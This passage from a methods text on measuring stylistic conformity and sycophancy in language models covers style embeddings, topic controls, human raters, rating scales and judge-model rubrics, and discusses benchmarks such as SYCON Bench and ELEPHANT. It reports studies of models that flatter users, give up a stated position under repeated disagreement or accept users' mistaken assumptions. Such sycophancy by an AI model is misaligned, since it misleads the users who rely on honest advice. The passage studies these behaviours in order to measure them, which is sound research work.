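The embedding recognised contractions almost perfectly when content was matched, but when content and style conflicted, it nearly always placed the paraphrase closer. That test is hard because paraphrases share many words, and the overall score of 42 percent was still far above the network's 5 percent before this training. The difference between the two results is a strong reason to match the content of the sources in a conformity experiment. Otherwise, a small change of subject could hide a model's switch from "do not" to "don't" after it reads a chatty source.

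Later embeddings have improved on this only slightly. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 embeddings and other text representations on 96 datasets. On a set of competing tests, the best version of StyleDistance scored 46 percent and the embedding from Wegmann and colleagues scored 32 percent. LUAR and STAR, two widely used families trained on authorship without such controls, scored between 11 and 14 percent. StyleDistance had been trained on some of the test data, and its lead over Wegmann's embedding shrinks to about two percentage points when those datasets are excluded.

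The same pattern appears in tests of whether two passages have the same author. In the table, 50 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Embedding | Topic can help | Topic cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| MSR | 89 | 56 |
| STAR | 88 | 58 |
| StyleDistance | 76 | 62 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | 79 | 66 |

A high score on an ordinary authorship test, where topic can help, is a poor reason to choose an embedding for measuring conformity, because the embeddings that did best on such tests did worst when topic could not help. The handling of long texts also affects which embedding does best. In a separate test on other languages, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that MSR came first when they cut long documents short, while StyleDistance and Wegmann's embedding did best when they averaged over each document's parts. An experimenter who compares long replies should check that the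 result holds under both methods.

Even after topic is removed, an embedding may capture only part of style. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split embeddings of news headlines into content and style. The separation worked poorly because the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. In one example, a headline about Queen Camilla's children has a stylistic counterpart about a professor's students that ends with "What to know about her students". Such an embedding would probably reflect a change from prose to bullets but could miss a change from a warm tone to a cold one.

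An embedding may also work better in some genres than in others. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, used Wegmann's embedding to tell the human continuation of a passage from one written by a language model, choosing whichever had the higher cosine similarity to the passage. This method was right every time for transcripts of speech but only 55 percent of the time for academic prose, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The models were told to imitate the passage, so some of the failures may reflect good imitation. Still, a finding of no conformity in academic prose would be weak evidence if it came from this embedding alone.

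### Controls for topic

Before testing a model, an experimenter can measure how strongly an embedding responds to topic. People write short texts on two topics in two styles, and the embedding scores pairs of them. The averages below are invented.

| | Same style | Different style |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Different topic | 0.56 | 0.44 |

A complete change of style lowers the similarity by 0.12, and a complete change of topic lowers it by 0.24. If a model's responses differ by 0.06 between two conditions, the cause could be half a change of style or a quarter of a change of topic, and the experimenter can't tell which from the score alone.

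Content-matched sources, such as the business and chatty replies about the washing machine, remove much of this ambiguity because their shared topic cancels out in the subtraction, as genre does. To check whether the responses still differ in content, the experimenter can repeat the subtraction with an embedding designed to capture meaning. If that difference is close to zero, topic is unlikely to explain a difference in style.

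In existing conversations, where the experimenter can't write the sources, the usual control is to shuffle the texts. The explanations a shuffle can rule out depend on what it keeps the same. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues paired tweets at random to create fake exchanges, and found that tweets in real exchanges were more alike in all 14 word classes. Random pairing removes shared topic, friendship and influence all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the real tweets similar. They used it only to show that there was some similarity to explain.

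A better shuffle for this purpose keeps the topic the same. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared each film character's line with the other character's next reply and with the reply after that, which is probably on the same topic because it belongs to the same conversation. Matching was always weaker with the later reply, sometimes much weaker. It also fell when the researchers shuffled each character's lines within a conversation. Topic alone therefore can't explain the matching between neighbouring lines. But an influence that lasts beyond the next reply would also raise the matching in both controls, so subtracting either control's matching could underestimate the total effect.

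The same idea works for a language model. The experimenter can prepare several sets of business replies about the washing machine, put one set in each prompt, and score each response for similarity to the set in its own prompt and to a set from another run. Both sets have the same topic and general style. If the response is closer to the set in its own prompt, the model has probably picked up particular phrases or other details of that set. If the two scores are equal but higher than when the prompt contains chatty replies, the model has adopted the general business style.

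## Human raters

Word counts and embeddings detect only the features that someone chose to count or that a network learned to represent. A human reader can also notice a reply's attitude toward the person it answers. Suppose the owner of the broken washing machine calls it "a faithful old friend" and asks whether to repair it. A reply that begins "You're quite right to want to keep it" is deferential, while one that begins "I'd love to help you save it!" sounds eager. "It has earned another chance" treats the machine as a companion, as the owner did, but repeats none of the owner's words. A program could search for these phrases if someone listed them, but there are many other ways to defer or sound eager, and people recognise most of them without a list.

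Speech research suggests that people notice convergence that single measurements miss. *Measuring phonetic convergence in speech production* (Pardo, 2013) describes an experiment in which 20 people repeated 80 short words after hearing other speakers say them. On average, the repetitions did not move significantly closer to the other speakers in duration, pitch or vowel sounds. Listeners still heard a resemblance that was missing from the same people's earlier recordings of the words. Pardo attributes this to speakers copying different features in different words, so the average change in each feature is small, but a listener can respond to whichever feature changed. A model could likewise copy bullet points in one reply and clipped sentences in the next.

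### Rating scales and blind comparisons

Raters can give each text a number on a scale. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), models continued conversations composed by professional writers. Raters compared each model's turn with the writer's, without knowing which was which. They scored the similarity of content from 1 to 5. For style, they judged whether the two turns felt as if "spoken by the same person". The style scale had only three levels because raters in a pilot study found five confusing.

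Scores also depend on how each rater uses the scale. One person may give nearly everything a 4 while another rarely goes above 2. When different people rate different texts, comparing the scores mixes differences between the texts with differences between the raters.

A blind comparison avoids this. The rater sees the source and two outputs for the same task, one from the exposed condition and one from the unexposed. Without knowing which is which, the rater picks the output closer in style to the source. Raters who differ in severity can still make the same pick. Both outputs come from the same model, so its usual style gives neither an advantage. The listeners in Pardo's example did this kind of test, with the other speaker's word as the source and the two recordings as the outputs.

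Comparisons suit qualities that come in degrees, such as similarity of style, better than yes-or-no judgments. In their pilots, Subasic and colleagues also tried asking raters which of two turns was the more reasonable continuation. The raters struggled, apparently because a turn either made sense or didn't, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question.

A pick also doesn't show which feature the rater noticed. *Speaking to a common tune* mentions a speech experiment that addressed this by giving all the recordings in a comparison the same pitch. Listeners then picked the imitation less often, so pitch must have been one of their cues. With text, the experimenter could turn every bulleted list into prose, repeat the comparison, and see how far the share of picks falls.

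### A comparison worked from counts

Suppose that raters make 300 comparisons and pick the exposed output 174 times, or 58 percent of the time. If exposure had no effect, they would pick it about half the time. The standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 300) ≈ 0.028,

and the 95 percent interval runs from about 52 to 64 percent. It excludes 50 percent, so this is evidence of conformity, though the effect is small.

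The figure of 58 percent is not the share of outputs that conformed, because a rater who sees no difference will still guess right half the time. If raters notice a move toward the source in a share *d* of the comparisons and guess in the rest, the expected share of picks is

*d* + (1 − *d*)/2.

Setting this equal to 0.58 gives *d* = 0.16. Under this simple model, raters noticed conformity in about one comparison in six. The interval for *d* runs from 5 to 27 percent.

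All this assumes that the 300 picks are independent. If five people judged each of 60 pairs, their picks would tend to agree, since some pairs differ more obviously than others. With a correlation of 0.3 between picks on the same pair, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 300 picks give only as much information as about 136 independent ones. The interval then runs from just under 50 to 66 percent, so chance could again explain the result. Collecting more pairs is better than collecting more picks on each pair. Picks by the same rater may also be related, so Pardo recommends a statistical model that allows for differences between listeners, speakers and words at once.

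### Raters who see no difference

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, ran a very similar comparison. GPT-4o answered the same request twice, once with a sample of an author's writing in the prompt and once without. Three raters then judged which answer better reflected the author's style. They could also choose both or neither, or say they couldn't tell.

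The raters most often said "both" and picked one of the two answers in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 cases. Their agreement on style was 64.1 percent, and 61.5 percent when the same people did a second round a month later. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two raters who each said "both" three quarters of the time would agree by chance in at least 56 percent of cases.

The data can't show whether GPT-4o hardly adopted the authors' styles or adopted them without the raters noticing. Jangra and colleagues point to the similar content of the two answers and the difficulty of judging long texts. An experimenter could learn more by removing the "both" option, because even a faint impression would then push the share of picks above half. Including pairs that a person had deliberately written in two different styles would also help. If raters fail on those pairs, a result near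 50 percent is weak evidence about the model.

Training in writing affects how raters judge style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers a passage by a well-known author and two imitations, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The readers were 28 people from graduate writing programmes and 516 other people with college degrees. When the model had only been prompted with examples, the published odds imply that the trained readers chose its imitation as closer in style about 29 percent of the time, and the other readers about 51 percent. The study would therefore have found no difference in style if it had used only the untrained group. The trained readers also agreed with each other more. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.10 among the others.

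When Chakrabarty and colleagues instead trained a model on each author's complete works, both trained and untrained readers clearly preferred its imitations, so untrained readers can detect some differences. The trained readers were much less likely to pick a text that an AI detector had flagged, so they may have marked texts down for sounding machine-written as well as judging their style. This possible bias matters less in a conformity test, because a model wrote both outputs.

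An experimenter can train ordinary raters by having them practise on pairs of texts with known differences, or hire professional readers, who are more expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $100 for ten style comparisons, so 300 would cost $3,000 at the same rate.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Deference and eagerness are hard to define, so researchers who want people to rate them need a carefully tested questionnaire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed one with 877 participants in three samples. Each participant read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

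The researchers began with 30 statements based on earlier research and dictionary definitions. After 291 participants rated these, the researchers kept eight that worked well and restored eight others that they considered important in theory. Another 291 people rated these 16, and the researchers used the ratings to choose the final eight. They then tested the final eight on new conversations with a third sample of 295 people. They dropped the statements about sincerity because ratings of them related inconsistently to the rest, although two of the five dictionary definitions describe sycophantic praise as insincere.

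Factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people rate alike, divided the eight into three groups:

- Uncritical Agreement has three statements, about supporting the user's viewpoint, disagreeing, and questioning the user's assumptions. The scoring reverses the last two.
- Obsequiousness also has three, about excessive flattery, eagerness to please, and trying to get into the user's good graces.
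- Excitement has two, about enthusiasm for the conversation and for engaging with the user.

Internal consistency, the degree to which the statements give similar results, was 0.86 in the second sample and 0.83 in the third. The usual coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, is approximately

α = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

where *k* is the number of statements and *r* the average correlation between them. With eight statements, 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43. This is good for a short scale, but it describes how one person's answers hang together and not whether two people agree about a chatbot.

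Raters in the second and third samples read conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Both samples rated the flattering chatbots higher on all three parts of the scale. Rehani and colleagues then had three language models rate all 838 conversations in the collection, once each. The table shows how many points higher the flattering chatbots scored.

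| | People, second sample | People, third sample | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.24 to 2.55 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 1.97 to 2.45 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.85 to 2.21 |
| Whole scale | 1.39 | 1.02 | 2.04 to 2.39 |

People's ratings also support keeping the parts of the score separate. Participants trusted a chatbot more if they found it excited and less if they found it obsequious, and a total score doesn't show this difference.

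The scale measures sycophancy, not whether the chatbot writes like the user. Uncritical Agreement is mostly about stance, but an experimenter could study stylistic conformity by collecting ratings of Obsequiousness and Excitement in exposed and unexposed conditions and checking, for example, whether replies are rated as more excited after an excited source.

The raters were also outsiders reading someone else's conversation, and users may notice less. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices used two chatbots to debug machine-learning code, one that endorsed their mistaken beliefs and one that corrected them. Seventy-one percent noticed no difference. Those chatbots differed in agreement rather than flattery, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to rely on users alone to report deference. Experimenters can still study users'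 impressions if the users don't know which condition they are in, as in *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), where a chatbot either kept one style or adapted to each participant's function words.

### The gap on Excitement

People rated the two kinds of chatbot about 0.4 points apart on Excitement, while the models rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points apart. The models' gaps were five times as large as people's on Excitement but only about one and a half times as large on the other two parts, so a tendency to use more of the scale probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

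A halo effect, in which one overall impression affects every rating, would explain this better. The models' gaps were similar on all three parts, as they would be if a single judgment that the chatbot was sycophantic had determined all eight ratings. People distinguished between the parts more than the models did.

Alternatively, people may have understood the statements differently from the models. They gave the challenging chatbots 3.5 to 3.6 for Excitement, above the midpoint of the scale, while the models gave them 2.3 to 3.0. A chatbot that keeps questioning someone's assumptions may well seem keen to engage, and one of the two statements is about engaging with the user. If so, the models tied excitement too closely to praise.

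The comparison was also uneven because the models rated every conversation in the collection, while each sample of people read only a small selection. The models' instructions also included short examples for each point on the scale. A fairer test would give people and models the same examples and the same conversations, including some in which the chatbot disagrees enthusiastically and some in which it agrees flatly. If a model's Excitement ratings rose with agreement alone, that would be strong evidence of a halo effect.

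Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. Their data support this for telling a flattering chatbot from a challenging one when the two had opposite instructions, but not for replacing people's Excitement scores with a model's.

### Human judgments and automatic scores

Automatic similarity scores can also differ from people's judgments. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked people to check ten summaries that GPT-4o had written for either young children watching television or busy managers. Participants rated how appropriate each summary was from 0 to 100, then edited it to suit the audience. The researchers used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare each summary with its edited version. A summary that already suited its audience should need little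 editing and have a high BERTScore.

The human ratings and the automatic scores correlated at only 0.37, so either one accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the other. The automatic score was therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether the style was right.

Gröner and Chiou's study was small, however. They recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished, then excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Some of the remaining 30 cut sentences but rephrased almost nothing. When a person dislikes a summary but makes little effort to rewrite it, the result is a low rating and a high similarity score, so part of the mismatch may come from low effort. Subasic and colleagues collected direct ratings of style similarity, which required no editing, but BERTScore's correlation with those ratings was 0.41, only slightly higher than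 the correlation in Gröner and Chiou's study.

### Improving the ratings

Tired raters take shortcuts, and the simplest remedy is to give each of them less to do. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people judge which of two passages better matched a literary style, and limited each person to five styles. Experimenters can also include texts whose correct rating is already known. Subasic and colleagues mixed in randomly chosen turns and reworded versions of the writer's own turn. The reworded turns got the highest marks and the random ones the lowest, as expected if the raters were paying attention.

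Such checks are also a better basis for excluding someone than the answers under study. Gröner and Chiou assumed that the first summary always needed editing, but a participant who left it alone may have thought it was fine. An experimenter should choose the exclusion rule before seeing the data and report the results with and without the exclusions, as they did.

What raters know about a text can cause halo effects. Haverals and Martin's participants chose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and versions by GPT-4. They picked GPT-4's version 47.8 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5 percent when the labels were swapped. The passages were the same, so the labels alone accounted for the 13.7-point difference. That is more than the 8 points by which the raters in the worked example exceeded chance, and a rater who knew which output was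 exposed could easily produce a false finding of conformity. Hiding the condition and shuffling the order of the outputs prevents this.

Even when raters are blinded, their opinion of the advice can affect how they judge its tone. Having different people rate each quality partly prevents this, because nobody carries a rating over from one question to the next. It also makes internal consistency easier to interpret, because a halo effect raises the correlations between one person's answers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had readers justify each choice in two or three sentences that referred to the text. An experimenter can use such explanations to find choices that were not based on style.

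Even rested, trained and blinded raters will disagree somewhat, because people differ about what makes two texts alike. One may focus on sentence length and another on warmth. In Jangra and colleagues' study, the raters agreed less about style than about content in both rounds. Subasic and colleagues' five raters all gave the same answer in only about a quarter of cases. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 ratings for each example. More raters make the average more precise, but an average can hide a split. If half the raters find a reply much closer to the source and half find it no closer, the experimenter should report both groups and look for the feature that divides them.

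## Judge models

A judge model can label far more text than people can. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared chatbots' websites with the interfaces that developers use. GPT-4o made all 57,000 of the study's judgments, which covered 19,000 written replies. At the $10 per comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their readers, human judgments would have cost $570,000. But a judge model may repeat the same mistake in every judgment, so the experimenter has to choose its questions carefully and find out where it errs.

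### Writing the rubric

The first step is to define one trait for the judge to label. It should be a trait that any reply can have, such as chattiness, rather than "conforms to the source", because no single reply can display conformity. The experimenter then compares the labels across conditions.

The definition goes into a rubric, a set of instructions that describes each possible score and usually includes examples called anchors. For *Social Sycophancy* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues started from definitions in the research literature and added examples of replies with and without the trait until the instructions were specific enough. They used advice written by both people and models, which makes a judge less likely to learn to recognise machine-written text instead of the trait.

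For the washing-machine example, the instruction could be: "Rate only the manner of the reply, from 1 (clipped business style) to 5 (very chatty). Ignore its recommendation, the quality of its advice and its length." The anchors could be:

| Score | Anchor that recommends repair | Anchor that recommends replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | • Repair. • Cost: one third of new machine. | • Replace. • Age: nine years. |
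| 2 | Repair is best. Cost is a third of a new machine. | Replacement is best. Age is nine years. |
| 3 | I would repair it. The repair costs a third of the price of a new machine. | I would replace it. The machine is nine years old. |
| 4 | I'd get it fixed, since that's only a third of the price of a new one. | I'd get a new one, since yours is nine years old. |
| 5 | Oh, I'd definitely get it fixed! It's only a third of the price of a new one! | Oh, I'd definitely get a new one! Yours is nine years old, after all! |

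Every score has an anchor for each recommendation, so the judge cannot infer the score from the recommendation. The judge answers a question about stance in a separate request: "Does the reply recommend repair, replacement or neither?" If the judge answered both questions at once, one answer could influence the other.

Each point on a rating scale also needs an anchor. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had four judge models rate replies for sycophancy from 1 to 5, but the rubric anchored only three of the points. The judges gave a 2 or a 4 in 0.8 to 3.3 percent of their votes, so in practice the scale had three points.

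The experimenter can test the rubric by changing a reply's recommendation and nothing else. If the reply's chattiness score changes, the judge is not scoring style separately from stance.

### Running the judge

A judge model can score one reply at a time or compare two. Scoring makes it easier to add a third condition later, because only the new replies need to be judged. Comparison is better for detecting small differences, since two replies with the same score may still differ in chattiness.

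In either case the judge shouldn't know which condition a reply came from. Even without a label, a phrase such as "I agree with the other advisers" reveals the condition. The experimenter can delete such phrases or report the result with and without the replies that contain them.

The judge also needs to see each pair in both orders, because it may favour whichever reply comes first. Suppose it compares 100 pairs this way and picks the exposed reply both times in 40 pairs, the unexposed reply both times in 24, and whichever reply comes first in the other 36. Only the first two groups, 64 pairs in total, give evidence about style. If exposure had no effect, the expected split would be 32 to 32 with a standard error of 4, so 40 is two standard errors above chance. Random ordering, with one comparison per pair, would also balance the judge's preference for the first reply, but it would not reveal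 that the judge's choice depended on the order in 36 of the pairs.

Several judges are better than one judge asked several times. In Keough's data, differences between replies accounted for 67 percent of the variation in sycophancy scores. Of the remaining noise, about 46 percent arose when the same judge scored the same reply differently on another attempt, and about 54 percent came from differences between judges. Averaging three votes from one judge leaves

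0.54 + 0.46/3 ≈ 0.69

of the noise. One vote from each of three judges costs about the same and leaves 0.33, if their errors are unrelated. The advantage is smaller in a conformity test, because a judge that is strict with every reply is equally strict in both conditions, and the strictness cancels in the subtraction.

The last step is to have people label a sample of replies from every condition. The experimenter can use some of these to improve the rubric but should set the rest aside as a calibration set until the rubric is final. A judge's accuracy on the replies used to improve its rubric would probably be higher than its accuracy on new ones.

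### Stance over five turns: SYCON Bench

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to find the point at which a model gives way. In the debate part of its three-part test, SYCON Bench, the model receives a position on one of 100 topics and has to defend it for five turns. The user answers each of the first four replies with the same message, disagreeing without giving a reason and asking for about 250 words. The judge, GPT-4o, reads the position and each reply, then answers only "aligned", "neutral" or "against".

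Two measures summarise these labels. Turn of Flip is the number of turns before the model's first reply that departs from its position, and Number of Flip is the number of changes from one turn to the next. Hong and colleagues reduce each label to aligned (1) or not aligned (0). For example, the labels aligned, aligned, neutral, aligned, against become 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, which gives a Turn of Flip of 2 and a Number of Flip of 3.

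The smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested held its position for an average of 0.83 turns and reversed an average of 2.63 times, while the largest held it for 4.90 turns and almost never reversed. A model that defends its position in the first reply scores at least 1, so with an average of 0.83, the smallest model must have failed to do so in at least 17 percent of debates. These failures can't be conformity to the user's objection, because the user had not yet objected.

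The debate part measures only stance, so a model that keeps its position but apologises more at every turn gets a perfect score. An experimenter could study style in the same conversations by having a judge model rate each reply for apology or warmth and checking whether the ratings rise as the user keeps objecting.

In the other two parts, the user's question contains a stereotype or a false assumption, and the judge decides whether the reply challenges it. The judge is again labelling stance, but the reply's style makes the stance harder to identify. Hong and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 100 cases from each part and found 98.4 percent agreement for debates, 86.4 percent for stereotypes and 81.0 percent for false assumptions. They attribute the lower figures partly to indirect replies, such as soft corrections. This is a problem for conformity tests because,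 if a gentle source makes a model's corrections gentler, the judge may record that the model has conceded when only its tone has changed.

### Style and content in ELEPHANT

Cheng and colleagues' test, ELEPHANT, covers both style and content. It is based on the sociological idea of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect someone's face by affirming them, or by not imposing on them or correcting them. In the original version, GPT-4o marked four traits as present or absent in language models' answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice and in people's answers to the same requests.

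| Trait | Models | People | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation: reassures and sympathises | 76% | 22% | Style |
| Indirect language: hedges, suggests instead of instructing | 87% | 20% | Style |
| Indirect action: recommends only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% | Content |
| Accepted framing: takes the user's assumptions for granted | 90% | 60% | Content |

The last column follows Cheng and colleagues' division. Accepted framing is the closest of the four to stance. For example, one user who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A reply that gives tips on fearlessness accepts the user's framing, while a reply that defends fear as useful does not.

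The researchers also used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, to see whether models excused posters whom the community had blamed. Excusing a poster is a moral endorsement, so this test also measures stance.

Later studies dropped indirect action and kept the other three judged traits, but the line between style and stance has become less clear. Klem and Peters define validation as affirming the user's perspective or behaviour. This could include both "that sounds painful", which is only sympathetic, and "you were right to be angry", which takes a side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes indirectness as avoiding direct guidance. A hedged instruction would differ from a plain one only in style, but a reply with no guidance also differs in content. To measure style alone, an experimenter would need to narrow both definitions.

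The distinction matters because the traits can change separately. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, ran ELEPHANT on two models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the Reddit posts, the changes in score were:

| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Accepted framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +46 points | +66 points | −11 points |
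| Llama 3.1 8B | +43 points | +51 points | +1 point |

The assistants sounded much more supportive and hesitant but hardly accepted more of the users' assumptions. Averaging the scores would hide this difference. Yang and colleagues combine two validation scores, one indirectness score and one framing score into a single figure. SmolLM3's combined score rose from 41.2 to 76.6 percent after training on example conversations. Three of the four components mostly measure style, so the model may have become kinder in tone without becoming much less critical.

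Style and stance aren't fully independent. Sun and colleagues amplified a feature inside Gemma that is active when the model addresses someone. Gemma's validation score on the Reddit posts rose by 31 points, and in SYCON Bench's debates it abandoned its position sooner, after 2.39 turns instead of 3.18.

ELEPHANT doesn't measure conformity as it stands, because it has no unexposed condition. The human answers show how other people reply, not how the model would have replied to a different message. To adapt the test to measure stylistic conformity, an experimenter could write a blunt and an emotional version of each request with the same facts, then compare the judge's labels for the two sets of replies. Both sets should come through the same interface, because a change of interface alone can produce a large difference. Klem and Peters found that DeepSeek absolved both sides of the same conflict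 in 43 percent of cases on its website and 82.3 percent through the developer interface.

To check the judge, three people labelled 150 replies for each trait. Their majority label matched GPT-4o's at least 83 percent of the time. These annotators knew the project and had discussed their disagreements after a pilot round, so the figure shows that GPT-4o applied the traits much as the researchers understood them, though users might understand them differently.

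### Tests of judges on style

Few studies have tested judge models directly on style. Abbas gave GPT-4o the same task as Wegmann and colleagues' embedding, which was to pick the human continuation of a passage over a language model's. The test used 600 passages, with the continuations in random order. The table shows the percentage of correct picks. Guessing would give 50%.

| Genre | Embedding, against GPT-4o's text | Judge, against GPT-4o's text | Judge, against Llama's text |
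|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70 | 96 | 100 |
| Academic prose | 55 | 73 | 87 |
| Blogs | 85 | 69 | 95 |
| Television and film scripts | 95 | 68 | 91 |
| News | 84 | 67 | 85 |
| Transcribed speech | 100 | 33 | 50 |
| All | 82 | 68 | 85 |

The judge did best in fiction, but it may have relied on plot rather than style. An author knows where the story is going, so a judge can look for the continuation that makes more sense. In transcribed speech, it mistook GPT-4o's text for the human's two times out of three. It may have taken tidy sentences as a sign of a human author, though the results don't show why it failed. Both methods are worth using because their weaknesses are so different.

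*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes a judge built for copyright questions, which often depend on whether one text imitates another without copying it. To compare the writing style of two texts, GPT-5-nano rates their similarity on six features, including vocabulary, sentence structure and rhythm. It rates each feature on a five-level scale from "clearly different" to "near-identical", then combines the ratings using fixed weights. Tone counts for only about 5 percent, because Scharrenberg and Sun consider it less stable and more dependent on topic. A conformity test would need to give tone more weight.

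Scharrenberg and Sun tested ten such scales, for style and for other qualities such as plot and parody. For each scale, they wrote five pairs of texts, each pair representing one level. Of the 250 judgments, more than four in five matched the intended level. Most errors were between neighbouring levels, and fewer than one in twenty judgments missed by more than one level. Pastiche, or affectionate imitation of a style, was one of the two hardest scales. They conclude that the judge is more reliable on very high or very low similarity than on borderline cases.

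Five pairs are very few for testing a judge of writing style, and no legal or literary expert labelled them. The test shows that the judge applies the rubric as the rubric's designers do. Real texts would probably be harder to judge, because nobody wrote them to fit a level of the rubric.

The scores from Keough's four judges also differed most in the middle of the scale. The average gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.14 points for replies with almost no sycophancy, 1.66 for those with moderate sycophancy and 0.63 for those with severe sycophancy. Part of this is unavoidable, since scores at the ends of the scale can vary in only one direction. But a model that partly adopts a source's style will often score in the middle, which is a good reason to use direct comparisons when the expected shift is small.

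### Sycophancy and refusal

Keough's study also tests whether raters can judge a reply's style separately from whether it refuses the request. Eight Gemini models answered prompts that invited flattery, false agreement or unethical help, and raters scored sycophancy and refusal on separate scales. A reply can flatter the user even while refusing. For example, one user wanted help claiming 90 percent of a house as a home office, and Gemini wrote that it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest". A human rater gave this reply the maximum score for sycophancy, but the judge model counted it as a refusal.

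Five people rated 73 of the replies and largely treated the two qualities as one. The more firmly they thought a reply refused, the less sycophantic they found it, with a correlation of 0.71. For the main judge, the correlation on the same replies was 0.07. On larger samples, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.41 for four judges from three laboratories.

The study can't show that the judges were more discerning. The panel was not independent, since Keough was one of the five raters and three others were his relatives. The raters agreed poorly on how sycophantic the replies were, and a halo effect may have linked their two ratings. They also knew his hypotheses, though that should have encouraged them to separate the two qualities.

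The comparison is also uneven. Keough chose the 73 replies mainly because the main judge's repeated votes on them disagreed. The judge's average scores for such replies are unusually noisy, which pulls correlations toward zero. The higher correlations come mostly from replies that the people never saw.

Agreement among the four judges is also weak evidence, because they all used a rubric that treats the qualities as separate. Keough concludes only that current judges apply the rubric this way. The people may have been partly right, because doing what someone wrongly asks is one way to please them.

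*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) illustrates how little such agreement can prove. Three trained examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 law exam answers. Where the grading rules didn't say how to assess an answer's reasoning, the examiners split between two coherent readings. The judges overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. Adding more judges, or choosing a judge for its agreement with the human panel, would have made the result look more certain without settling which reading was better.

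A better test of Keough's question would use replies written for the purpose: a flattering refusal, a curt refusal, flattering help and curt help. A rater who can separate sycophancy from refusal should give both flattering replies high scores for sycophancy.

### Content, length and the judge's own style

A judge told to ignore content may still be influenced by it. Scharrenberg and Sun gave their judge this instruction for comparing vocabulary, then used the judge to score a small Llama model before and after training on Dutch literary works in translation. For one set of English passages, the average style score rose from 0.18 to 1.00 and the average content score from 0.21 to 0.99. Both high scores were correct, because the trained model was reproducing passages word for word. But because the scores rose together, they don't show whether the judge can distinguish style from content. Testing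 that requires pairs of texts with the same content in different styles, and pairs with different content in the same style.

Length is harder to deal with. In a sample of 1,200 replies, Keough found a correlation of 0.18 between a reply's length and its sycophancy score, rising to 0.55 for prompts in which the user claimed authority. Judges may score replies as more sycophantic because they are longer, or flattery may take more words. A simple length bias can't fully explain the results, because the correlation was −0.16 for prompts in which the user demanded praise, where the most flattering replies were short and effusive.

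A change in length may itself be conformity, so a program should measure length separately. The experimenter can test whether length also affects the judge's other scores by adding a few neutral sentences to some replies and having the judge score them again.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In Abbas's test, GPT-4o was less accurate against its own continuations than against Llama's in all six genres. The embedding was almost equally accurate against both models, at 82 and 81 percent, which suggests that the judge was partly mistaking its own style for a human's, rather than GPT-4o simply being the better imitator. Keough found no such leniency in a different task, where his Gemini judge rated Gemini's replies 0.34 points more sycophantic on average than a DeepSeek judge did.

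A judge's preference for one model's text mostly cancels out in a conformity test, but it may not if the tested model is also the judge. The unexposed reply is then in the judge's default style, while the exposed reply has moved away from it. A judge that prefers its own style would therefore be biased toward the unexposed reply. Using a judge from another developer avoids this.

### When the judge reads the source

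A judge that reads the source may be influenced by it too, which could change its labels. There is little direct evidence of this for judgments of style, but what a judge sees can change its verdict. Selch and colleagues' judges gave different verdicts when they could see part of the scientific paper.

The simplest way to keep the source from influencing the judge is to leave it out of the judge's prompt. A judge can rate chattiness without the other advisers' replies. To rate how closely a reply resembles the source, the judge must be given the source, and the same source should then accompany the replies from both conditions, so that a general shift in the judge's scores cancels when one condition's scores are subtracted from the other's. To measure the shift, the experimenter can have the judge rate the chattiness of the same unexposed replies three times: alone, beside the business replies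 and beside the chatty ones. Because the replies are identical each time, any consistent difference comes from the judge.

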